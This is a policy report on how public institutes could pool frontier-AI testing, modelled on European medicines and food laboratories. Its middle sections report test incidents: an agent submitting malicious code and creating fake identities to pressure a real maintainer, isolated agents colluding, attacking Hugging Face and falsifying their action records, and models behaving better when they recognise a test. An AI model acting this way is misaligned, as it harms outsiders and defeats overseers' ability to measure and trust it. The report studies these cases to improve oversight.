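The exercise also tested whether other AI models could replace human graders. On average, one judge model disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and both were usually too lenient. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This is a good argument for pooling, because few institutes employ people who can grade an agent's work in all of these languages.

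### How settings changed the results

The cybersecurity strand used two other models, Model E and Model F, and two public sets of hacking puzzles. Intercode has 79 puzzles and Cybench has 40 harder ones. Each model made ten attempts at each puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. The upper limit for one full round was therefore:

119 puzzles × 10 attempts × 2 models × 2.5 million = about 6 billion tokens

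Actual use was lower because many attempts ended early. It still made sense for the institutes to divide the variations among themselves rather than each run all of them.

| Setting | What the institutes changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E got worse at high values, Model F changed little |
| Token limit | From 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
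| Number of attempts | Up to ten per puzzle | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
| Instructions | Two versions with more guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Removed one of the two main tools for running commands | Slightly lower scores and much higher token use |

The choice of puzzles affected the results more than any of these settings did. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode puzzles but only about 11% of the Cybench puzzles, so readers can learn little from a claim that a model "can hack" unless they know which test was used.

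Temperature had the clearest effect of the settings. As the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%. Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F was steadier because two other settings already limited the randomness of its output. Two institutes could therefore report the same temperature and still run different tests, just as the laboratories measuring an impurity in albumin used different reaction times.

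The report's list of key findings reverses this result, naming Model F as the one that declined. UK AISI repeats the error in its summary, so another institute that read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

Technical faults caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or an unavailable service, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable models would probably have worked around many of these problems, so the recorded scores may be too low.

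The finding on token limits was soon out of date. Both models stopped benefiting from extra tokens before they reached one million, but Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might continue to benefit. A year later, the British institute found that frontier models did benefit from higher limits. If a network had made the 2025 limit a binding standard, it would by then have been underestimating new models.

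The exercise was not a proficiency test, because nobody set a right answer and scored each institute against it. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, so the results do not show whether Japan or Kenya would have got the same pass rates by running the tests themselves. The network could find out fairly cheaply by having every institute test the same open model on the same tasks and comparing the scores.

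### The EU's new powers

The exercises relied mainly on public benchmarks and partly on models that anyone can download. A public body needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to test a closed frontier model before its release. Within the network, the EU has gone furthest towards establishing that power.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

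The Office has few people to use these powers. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office has 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The safety team is about the size of the Danish medicines laboratory, which can send work to dozens of other laboratories. An expert quoted in the same article wants the Office to focus on the few companies that develop the most capable models.

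The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two teams during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring them to about 110 people. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

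Outsiders are supposed to fill part of the gap. The Office has put out a tender for technical help in six lots, divided by type of risk. It can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose two-year terms began in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. The panel's remit includes evaluation methods and the classification of models. Its members can judge whether a test was sound, but they work part-time and cannot replace a laboratory.

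Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure", the Act's closest equivalent to an EU reference laboratory. Such a structure would test AI systems at the request of authorities, develop new methods and give independent technical advice.

The Commission does not appear to have announced a designation by early December 2026. In July it adopted an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that provides for a call to establish EU evaluation capacity, according to Digital Policy Alert. This suggests that the EU still lacked the capacity it wanted a month before enforcement began. In food control, the Commission could choose among laboratories that had tested for pesticides for years. Few public laboratories in Europe have comparable experience with frontier models, so the Commission may have to pay to build up the first laboratory before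 designating it.

### Money, staff and legal power in different places

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year, roughly eight times that of the US center, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model. The EU's AI Office can compel access but has only 38 people in its safety team. The US center has no licensing power, but it is in the country where most of the leading developers are based.

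That location has brought the US center access to companies' models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since its early days. But Gizmodo reported in June that the center's ability to share findings with the public was in doubt. If the center can neither publish its findings nor share them with other members in confidence, those members gain little from its access.

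In principle, the three bodies could complement each other, with British testers supplying skill, the EU the legal right to access a model, and the Americans early contact with developers. This exchange would need rules on confidential information, like those that let European medicines laboratories share results with Britain, Canada and Australia, but the network does not appear to have such rules.

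### When Washington asked developers to wait

In September 2026 the British institute's access turned out to depend on the White House, which wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The reason quoted in the article was "because they're American companies".

The companies' consent was already uncertain. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Earlier, in August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" with early access under the new American framework for testing models.

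The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with the British institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The reports of the request and its reversal were 16 days apart, which is long enough for a company to release a model. The reversal removed an obstacle but gave Britain no right to access, so access again depends on each company's willingness and on the US government not changing its position a second time.

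Brexit is a partial parallel. Britain's vaccine laboratory, NIBSC, lost its role in European batch release but could still test vaccines for the British market. By contrast, a British AI tester that loses access to an American model cannot test it for anyone until it is on sale.

Britain and Canada have agreed to coordinate their evaluations. This should reduce duplicate work, but it cannot by itself give either country access to a model from a company in a third country.

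### The call for mandatory testing

Several governments want to replace this voluntary access with a legal requirement. On 21 September 2026, the presidents and prime ministers of 20 countries launched an appeal led by Finland and Norway, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Its text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), warns that AI systems have recently bypassed test safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. By the next day, the signatories represented 21 countries and the European Commission.

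The signatories want companies to test every frontier model before launch and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that they also want governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can obtain trusted evaluations. They ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance.

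If governments acted on this call for mandatory testing, they would solve the access problem but create a shortage of testers. The call refers to "qualified external experts", which could mean public institutes or private auditors. Either would face firm deadlines under mandatory testing. Medicines laboratories can meet theirs because they usually have a year or more to learn the methods for a new vaccine.

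The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from November, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission signed it, and all four take part in the AI evaluation network. Britain, France, Japan and the United States also belong to the network but did not sign, and neither did China or India. Without the United States and China, the signatories would have to enforce a testing requirement by making access to their markets conditional on it. The EU can credibly threaten to withhold access because companies want to sell there, but a small country acting alone might not get the model.

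## Where the comparison between medicines, food and AI fails

Medicines and food cannot react to a laboratory test, but AI models can sometimes recognise one, and they have acted against real people and companies during testing. Models can also change between tests. These and other differences limit what an AI testing network could copy from the medicines and food networks, although several are smaller than they first appear. Much of the recent evidence comes from two tests that went wrong in July 2026.

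### Two tests that went wrong

UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with AI agents based on seven models. The challenge took place on a simulated network, but the agents could use the real internet. In ten runs, they took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

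The other test was OpenAI's own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had been given a task that was unintentionally impossible. The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

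AISI then examined whether other models would behave like Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight models that faced hacking challenges in 100 simulated scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
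|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

### A batch is fixed, but a model changes

A vaccine certificate covers one batch, which the company cannot alter afterwards, whereas an AI developer can alter a model and keep its name. About a month after AISI first tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model. This checkpoint was the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate of attempted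 attacks in AISI's simulations fell from 60% to 0.3%, so a certificate for one would have been useless for the other.

Tools and instructions add more variation. Members of the AI evaluation network agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but UK AISI reports that they have not settled how to do so. Singapore's institute has since published advice that includes building realistic test environments and judging how a system reached its result.

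Medicines can also change, both in manufacturing and in preparation for use. Huahai's valsartan changed when the company changed its process, and the Danish OMCL tested radioactive medicines in the form that hospitals prepare from a kit. An AI tester could similarly test a model with a typical set of tools and instructions. It could also record the exact version behind each result and repeat the most important tests after an update, much as the OMCL network can add tests when a vaccine's manufacturing process changes.

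This works for the developer's own changes if the developer reports them. It cannot cover every tool that customers might add, and some behaviour takes longer to appear than a test lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review. The institute concludes that tests before release are still necessary, but that control should rest mainly on gradual release, monitoring and incident handling. Medicines regulators also keep sampling products and collecting defect reports long after authorisation.

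### Few AI risks have an agreed limit

A chemist who finds that tablets contain 97.2% of the labelled amount of sitagliptin can check that figure against the limit to see whether they pass. Nobody has set a limit for how often an AI model may try to attack an outsider, so AISI could rank the eight models but not pass or fail them. The AI evaluation network has not even agreed whether a test should start from a risk model, which is a theory of how the behaviour being measured could lead to real harm.

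Medicines regulators had to derive their limit for NDMA from tests on rats and a level of risk they considered acceptable. Governments could also choose an acceptable level of risk for AI, but they have no equivalent of the rat data to translate that level into a test score.

Even if there were a limit, a tester would need many runs to show that a model meets it. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, but its true rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 1%, using the shortcut of dividing three by the number of tests. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 attempted attacks.

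Public laboratories often test products without a numerical limit. When Danish chemists looked for undeclared drugs in sleep supplements, any such drug would have counted as a finding. Governments could likewise count any attempt by an AI system to attack a stranger as a finding. For less clear-cut behaviour, according to UK AISI, France's institute recommends deciding before a test which decision it will inform and which results would change that decision. A testing body could then set thresholds for action, such as further tests or a warning to the developer. Governments should find these thresholds easier to agree on than a definition of "safe", but two governments could still choose different ones.

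### The score depends on the tester's effort

A model's score depends partly on how the tester sets up the run. In AISI's simulations, Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory before the planned end of the test in 153 of 200 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's 8% rate could have been higher in longer runs.

The wording of a question can matter as much. AISI also replayed the July incident in simulation with several models and asked them separately whether continuing the attack would harm a real person. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they answered yes. When AISI asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

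Results from biological tests of medicines vary too, as the influenza proficiency test and the counts of viral genomes in gene therapies showed. Testing a reference preparation alongside the product reduces the problem, because if the cells respond weakly one day, both readings fall and their ratio stays about the same.

An AI tester can borrow this idea by running a familiar open model alongside the new one. An unexpectedly low score for the familiar model would suggest a broken tool or a wrong setting. But the ratio is reliable only if the product and the reference respond to conditions in the same way, and AI models often do not, as the network found when it raised the temperature setting for Models E and F. A reference model would therefore help to detect a faulty set-up, but it could not show that the tester had achieved the new model's best possible performance.

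Testers can partly make up for this by reporting how the score rose as they used more time and computing power. If the score was still rising when they stopped, readers should treat the final score as a minimum.

### Published tests can leak into training

The EDQM can sell a reference standard to laboratories worldwide without making it less useful, but a published AI test may lose its value because its questions can end up in a model's training data. Canada's institute recommends withholding some test sets partly for this reason, as UK AISI explains.

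A description of the test can influence the result even if the questions stay secret. The OpenAI agents had read the published paper on the test they were taking. According to METR, the agents concluded from it that the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers, and many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. OpenAI had not included such a check. METR found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts (the records of individual runs), although all the cases it saw were small.

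Medicines laboratories face a similar problem with falsifiers who know the method, and they too benefit from keeping some tests secret. AISI's approach makes new AI tests fairly easy to produce, because software wrote the 100 scenarios and could write more. Testers would still have to compare each new set with the old one, as laboratories do when they replace a biological reference preparation. Otherwise a model might seem to have improved only because the new questions were easier.

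Keeping a test secret from the developer is harder with AI than with medicines or food. A closed model normally runs on computers that the developer controls, so the test questions have to pass through them. The tester needs either a binding promise from the developer not to store the questions or train on them, or a copy of the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor. Secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to contest a result. Another public institute could check the test in confidence, which would be one practical reason for having a network.

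### Models sometimes recognise a test

Newer models may behave better in tests partly because they recognise that they are being tested, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The paper examines how alignment failures contributed to the July attack. It defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within the limits people have set.

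Järviniemi and colleagues searched each model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task, for signs that it recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45% of its answers. The newer Anthropic models were much more aware of being tested, and they also attacked far less. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

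A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing, and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the tester will measure:

(1 − 0.9) × 10% = 1%

In real use, if nothing made the model suspicious, the rate would be ten times as high.

A model can also look worse than it is if it identifies its surroundings as simulated, because it may then do things that it would not do in a real system. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output correctly described the tool results as fabricated, so its 32% rate may be too high. AISI therefore left the model out of the main analysis of the replayed July incident.

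However, a model's statement that nothing is real should not excuse its behaviour. In July, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as a simulated persona. For the replays, the researchers edited the summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run that included all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit warning not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Its arguments for a simulation were often poor. In 12% of its answers about the maintainer, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026.

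The contrast with medicines is partly overstated, because people also adapt to medicines tests. Laboratory staff usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, and falsifiers adapt their products to the standard methods. Inspectors can get around this by taking a pack from a pharmacy without warning, or by using a test the falsifier did not expect. A surprise test is less reliable with an AI model, because the model may recognise it from the content alone.

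For now, testers can report a model's score together with how often it suspected it was being tested, as AISI did. That figure is useful but incomplete, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence, and are the nearest equivalent to a pack of medicine taken from a pharmacy for testing. But developers hold most of these records, and customers have good reasons to want them kept private.

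### The test itself can cause harm

An OMCL that tests a tablet rarely puts anyone outside the laboratory at risk. At AISI, agents being tested acted against outsiders between 25 and 28 July before the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. A mistake in the instructions had also made the task look impossible by permitted means in some runs, but agents went beyond what was permitted in other runs too.

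Developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models entered outside companies' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic did not discover one case, from January 2026, until August or later because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

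Biological laboratories have long handled dangerous material, and they have also had accidents. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. The sensible response is better containment, which AISI has pursued. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI no longer gives models open internet access as standard in its cyber tests. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it simulated all the outside services for GPT-6 Astra so the model could not reach anyone real.

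This solves most of the safety problem but makes the results harder to interpret, because a model may recognize the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra often did. For some questions, testers will need a more realistic environment with strict controls. Those controls require security staff as well as AI specialists, and a small institute may struggle to afford both. The most dangerous tests should therefore probably take place at a few well-equipped sites, as work on the most dangerous animal viruses does.

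### An unreleased model is not on sale

Inspectors can take a medicine from a pharmacy without asking its manufacturer, but a public body that wants to test an unreleased model has to ask the developer for it. Britain learned in September 2026 that even a developer willing to share a model may have to wait for its own government.

Investigators also depend on the developer after an incident. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. The team could not run the main model involved. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it, and praises the company for sharing so much. But the agreed dates ended on 13 July, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued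 after that.

Vaccine laboratories cannot buy unreleased batches either, but they receive samples because Article 114 lets a country require them before sale. The difference is therefore mainly legal, and the AI Office's new powers have started to narrow it in the EU. Unlike batch release for many vaccines, though, the AI Act does not require a public test before every release.

Once a model is on sale, a public body can buy access like any other customer and test the safeguards that the public will encounter. It cannot measure the model's full ability this way, because the developer's filters remain on. Customer access would also have been insufficient for AISI's analysis of test recognition, which required the full chains of thought that customers of closed models usually cannot see.

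### A few companies make the leading models

All eight models in AISI's simulations came from two San Francisco companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and a few others also make frontier models, but a testing body that loses access to one developer still can't test a large share of them. The AI evaluation network's ten members include the United States but not China, which also has major developers.

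A tester that depends on so few companies may hesitate to offend them. METR writes that its work relies on good relationships with developers, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

The dependence extends to the testing tools. AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run its simulations and classify the results, including those for Opus 5 itself. This is not unusual, since OMCLs also use reagents from the manufacturers they check, but a blind spot in Opus 5 could affect the scores of all eight models. Repeating part of the classification with another company's model and having people check a sample would reduce that risk.

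Having few developers also helps, because an AI network could plausibly test every important new model from a handful of companies, whereas medicines laboratories face thousands of products and can test only a small share of them each year. Medicines with a single manufacturer are common too, and the OMCL network copes with them largely because a manufacturer that refused to cooperate with batch release could not sell its vaccine in the countries that require it. Most members of the AI network have no comparable power over developers, so if a developer withdrew its models, adding more laboratories would not help.

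## Building a pooled AI testing network and estimating what it could cover

Several governments and researchers have proposed that AI institutes pool their testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models that anyone can download, argues that the institutes could develop common standards by coordinating their expertise and resources. It adds that their priorities differ, since Singapore's institute seems more interested in particular applications than in frontier models.

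The declaration the Dutch government published in November 2026 goes further. Nine national leaders signed it, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan, as did companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. They promised a common evaluation framework, results in a standard format and a shared public repository. But the developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate", so each company can still decide when to support it.

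Critics doubt that the existing AI evaluation network can deliver this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal" because the United States has withdrawn from joint testing. This criticism is partly right. The United States did not take part in the third joint exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published exercise since. But the network completed its first common guidance in July 2026, and the United States is still a member.

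*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also criticizes how members share the work. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The records show no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any of the three exercises, and they do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. The paper recommends that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise and be free to publish.

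### Eight steps and their warning signs

A network that took these criticisms seriously would have eight things to settle, roughly in this order.

| Step | Choice to make | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Whether institutes test by law or by invitation | A developer refuses access and releases the model anyway |
| Common protocols | Which settings everyone must use and which each tester may adapt | Two institutes get different scores and cannot explain why |
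| Peer audit | Who joins the auditors from other institutes | Audits never find a serious fault, or lapse without renewal |
| Two institutes for each risk area | Which one leads and which is the deputy | The deputy has not run the tests for a year |
| One recognised test per model version | Which changes make a new version | Members repeat tests because they distrust each other |
| Alerts | What members and developers must report, and how fast | Institutes learn of incidents from the press |
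| Emergency reserve | How much capacity to leave unplanned | Routine tests use up the reserve |
| Funding | Who pays to keep rarely used skills | A government closes a specialist team without notice |

The network needs access to models first because the other steps depend on it. In the United States, that access depends on developers' consent. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but that developers are invited, not required, to take part. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, also describes the early access that companies have given outside evaluators as voluntary. The EU's AI Office can demand access, so the most practical start may be for institutes elsewhere to help it with tests, if confidentiality rules allow.

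The American framework is also a warning about secrecy, because the government has not published it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, asks President Trump to release it. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) fear that the government is quietly deciding which companies get a head start. A pooled network should keep its test questions secret but publish its rules, so developers can see that it treats them equally.

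Common protocols need not take as long to produce as a pharmacopoeia text. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that once institutes agree on the steps for testing a particular risk and apply them in their own countries, they have a standard. Setting the required computing power is harder, because any fixed number of tokens soon becomes too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes work on "minimum informative budgets", which testers would find by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks when it can use more tokens. A protocol could require that check instead of specifying a number of tokens.

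For peer audits, the network could copy the medicines laboratories' three-day visits and add an auditor from outside the network. Its members would also need to test the same open model regularly and compare their results.

An AI network could also divide the risk areas among groups modelled on the medicines network's specialised programmes, with separate groups for hacking, biological weapons, fraud and other risks. Milne explains that each programme has its own terms of reference, advisory group and plan of work, and that an OMCL needs the relevant skills to join. Under a similar arrangement, Kenya's institute, which wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, could help to lead the fraud group without first building a biology team.

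The rule of one recognised test per version would save the most work, and it is the hardest to agree on. Members would have to accept each other's measurements, though each government could still decide whether the measured risk was acceptable. Members would also need a rule for updates. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every finding should include its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. After an update, the institutes could repeat only the tests whose results the change might affect.

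Developers as well as institutes should have a duty to send alerts, because the developer is often the first to notice a fault. The November declaration calls for rapid alert systems, but it does not commit to a new mechanism for sharing information about incidents, only to exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Members should agree in advance what share of capacity to keep in reserve, then split the cost of that reserve and require notice of closures, as in the earlier example of five countries sharing a test method.

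### How much ten institutes could test

An invented example shows what pooling could achieve. Suppose developers release 12 important models a year and the network tests each in six risk areas. If a test campaign covers one model in one area, the network needs:

12 models × 6 risk areas = 72 campaigns a year

Suppose also that there are ten institutes and each can run nine campaigns a year.

| Situation | Campaigns possible | Share of needed campaigns covered |
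|---|---|---|
| One institute alone | 9 of 72 | 12.5% |
| Ten institutes together | 90, with 72 needed | 100%, with 18 left for repeats |
| Developers admit only two institutes | 18 of 72 | 25% |
| One institute drops out | 81, with 72 needed | 100%, with 9 left for repeats |
| Each campaign takes twice as much work | 45 of 72 | 62.5% |
| Each model has one update that needs full retesting | 90 of 144 | 62.5% |

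Ten institutes can run 90 campaigns whether or not they cooperate, so pooling adds no capacity here. But without a plan, they might all test the same few models for hacking skills. If they all chose the same nine campaigns, together they would cover only 12.5%.

The 18 repeats are worth having because they let a second institute check a quarter of the results. They can also serve as the emergency reserve, but a campaign used for an emergency is no longer available for a repeat.

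Assigning two institutes to each area leaves some areas with more spare capacity than others. Six areas need 12 places, so two of the ten institutes must each cover two areas. If those two are paired only with institutes that work in a single area, two areas have room for six repeats a year and the other four have room for only one or two. The network should therefore assign the best-staffed pairs to the areas where a wrong result would do the most harm.

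Coverage depends more on access than on any of these details. If only two institutes were admitted, the network could test three models in all six areas, leaving nine untested. The other eight institutes could still write tasks and analyse records, but that would raise coverage only if it saved the two testers enough time to run more campaigns.

The example also treats all institutes as equal, but their capacities differ. Suppose one large institute could run 45 campaigns and the other nine could run five each. The total would still be 90, but losing the large institute would reduce coverage to 62.5%. A similar loss nearly happened in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold unreleased models from the British institute.

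AISI reports that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, or roughly 15 a year, so it is realistic for a large institute to at least look at 12 models a year. But AISI may not have tested each system in six areas, and most members of the network are much smaller.

Institutes could cover more by starting with light tests. According to UK AISI, France's institute recommends doing these first to see whether there are signs that justify a deeper look. If a light test took a quarter of the work of a full campaign, the two admitted institutes could screen all 72 combinations, but they would have no capacity left to follow up on anything they found. Light tests are also most likely to miss abilities that take skill and computing power to bring out, so a clean result should not count as full coverage.

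### Public budgets and developers' resources

The British institute's budget is due to fall from £66 million to £60 million a year and stay there until 2029/30, according to DSIT, the ministry that funds it.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress would authorise $20 million a year for the US center, compared with up to $10 million in 2026. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

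There seems to be no comparable figure for what developers spend on testing, but their total resources are of a different order. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suppose it spread that commitment over ten years and used one thousandth of it for testing:

$800 billion ÷ 10 × 0.001 = $80 million a year

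That is about equal to the British institute's whole budget, from a tiny share of one company's computing. The ten years and the one thousandth are guesses, but OpenAI's test with 1,200 agents and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts also suggest that developers test on a large scale. A pooled network therefore could not match the number of tests developers run.

It could probably afford the 72 campaigns, at least with today's easier tasks. In one set of hacking challenges, AISI found that an average run cost from under $1 to about $20 for most tasks, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. If a campaign had 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, the computing would cost:

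100 × 10 × $20 = $20,000 for one campaign, or $1.44 million for 72

At $100 a run, the total would be $7.2 million. Ten governments could easily share that cost, but it would use most of the US center's 2026 budget.

Harder tasks could make these sums too low. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks, and none completed its 20-hour simulated attack with fewer than 30 million. Newer models also gain more from a higher token limit. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model went from reliably completing tasks that take a human about 40 minutes to completing ones that take about four hours. If the network's tasks needed ten times as many tokens at the same price per token, the most expensive version of the 72 campaigns would cost $72 million. Falling token prices would offset part of that increase.

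Pooling removes the cost of unnecessary repetition, but somebody still has to pay for each campaign once. A secure test site would cost just as much to build, although fewer countries may need one. Every member still needs a few people who can read another institute's report and advise their own government. The network would also add costs for a secretariat, audits and comparison tests.

Governments also cannot solve the problem just by building supercomputers. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, which is useful for testing open models and analysing results. But the developer of a closed model usually provides the computing power, so it decides how fast testers can work and what they pay, unless the law says otherwise.

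### What developers could be made to supply

Vaccine manufacturers already have to help the laboratories that check them, and most of what they provide has an equivalent in AI.

| A vaccine manufacturer supplies | An AI developer could supply |
|---|---|
| Written test procedures | The prompts, tools and settings from its own evaluations |
| Critical reagents | The exact version for release, with filters switched off, and enough computing power to test it |
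| Reference material | A fixed older version with known scores |
| A forecast of batches | Planned release dates and major updates |
| The record of how it made and tested the batch | Full results and transcripts of its own tests |

The developer's prompts and tools would help most with elicitation, because an institute could build on months of the company's experience. Testers could also run an older version with known scores to help them spot a faulty set-up, as they can with a familiar open model.

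The institute should first run the company's tests to show that it can get the same result. It should then run its own tests, which the company has not seen, so that it can find problems the company missed.

Some developers already share a lot with outside evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to let evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals do not. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes more, including access to models' internal workings, records of training and interviews with staff.

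A legal duty would also need a deadline that gives companies a reason to cooperate. The batch release deadline does this well because the laboratory's 60 days start only once the manufacturer has sent everything. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that sent its material late would delay its own release. The institutes would also need a fixed deadline, or they could hold up a model indefinitely by working slowly.

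### One central agency instead of a network

A single international agency could do the testing itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and suggests that it could build on the institutes' cooperation. The paper points out that developers will not want to arrange access differently for each country, supply the same information repeatedly or go through repeated tests that produce the same evidence.

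An agency would address that complaint better than a loose group of institutes, because it would have one contract with each developer and one set of secure premises. It would not have to persuade ten governments to trust each other's staff, and it could hire enough specialists in each field to keep them in practice. These are strong advantages for the most dangerous tests.

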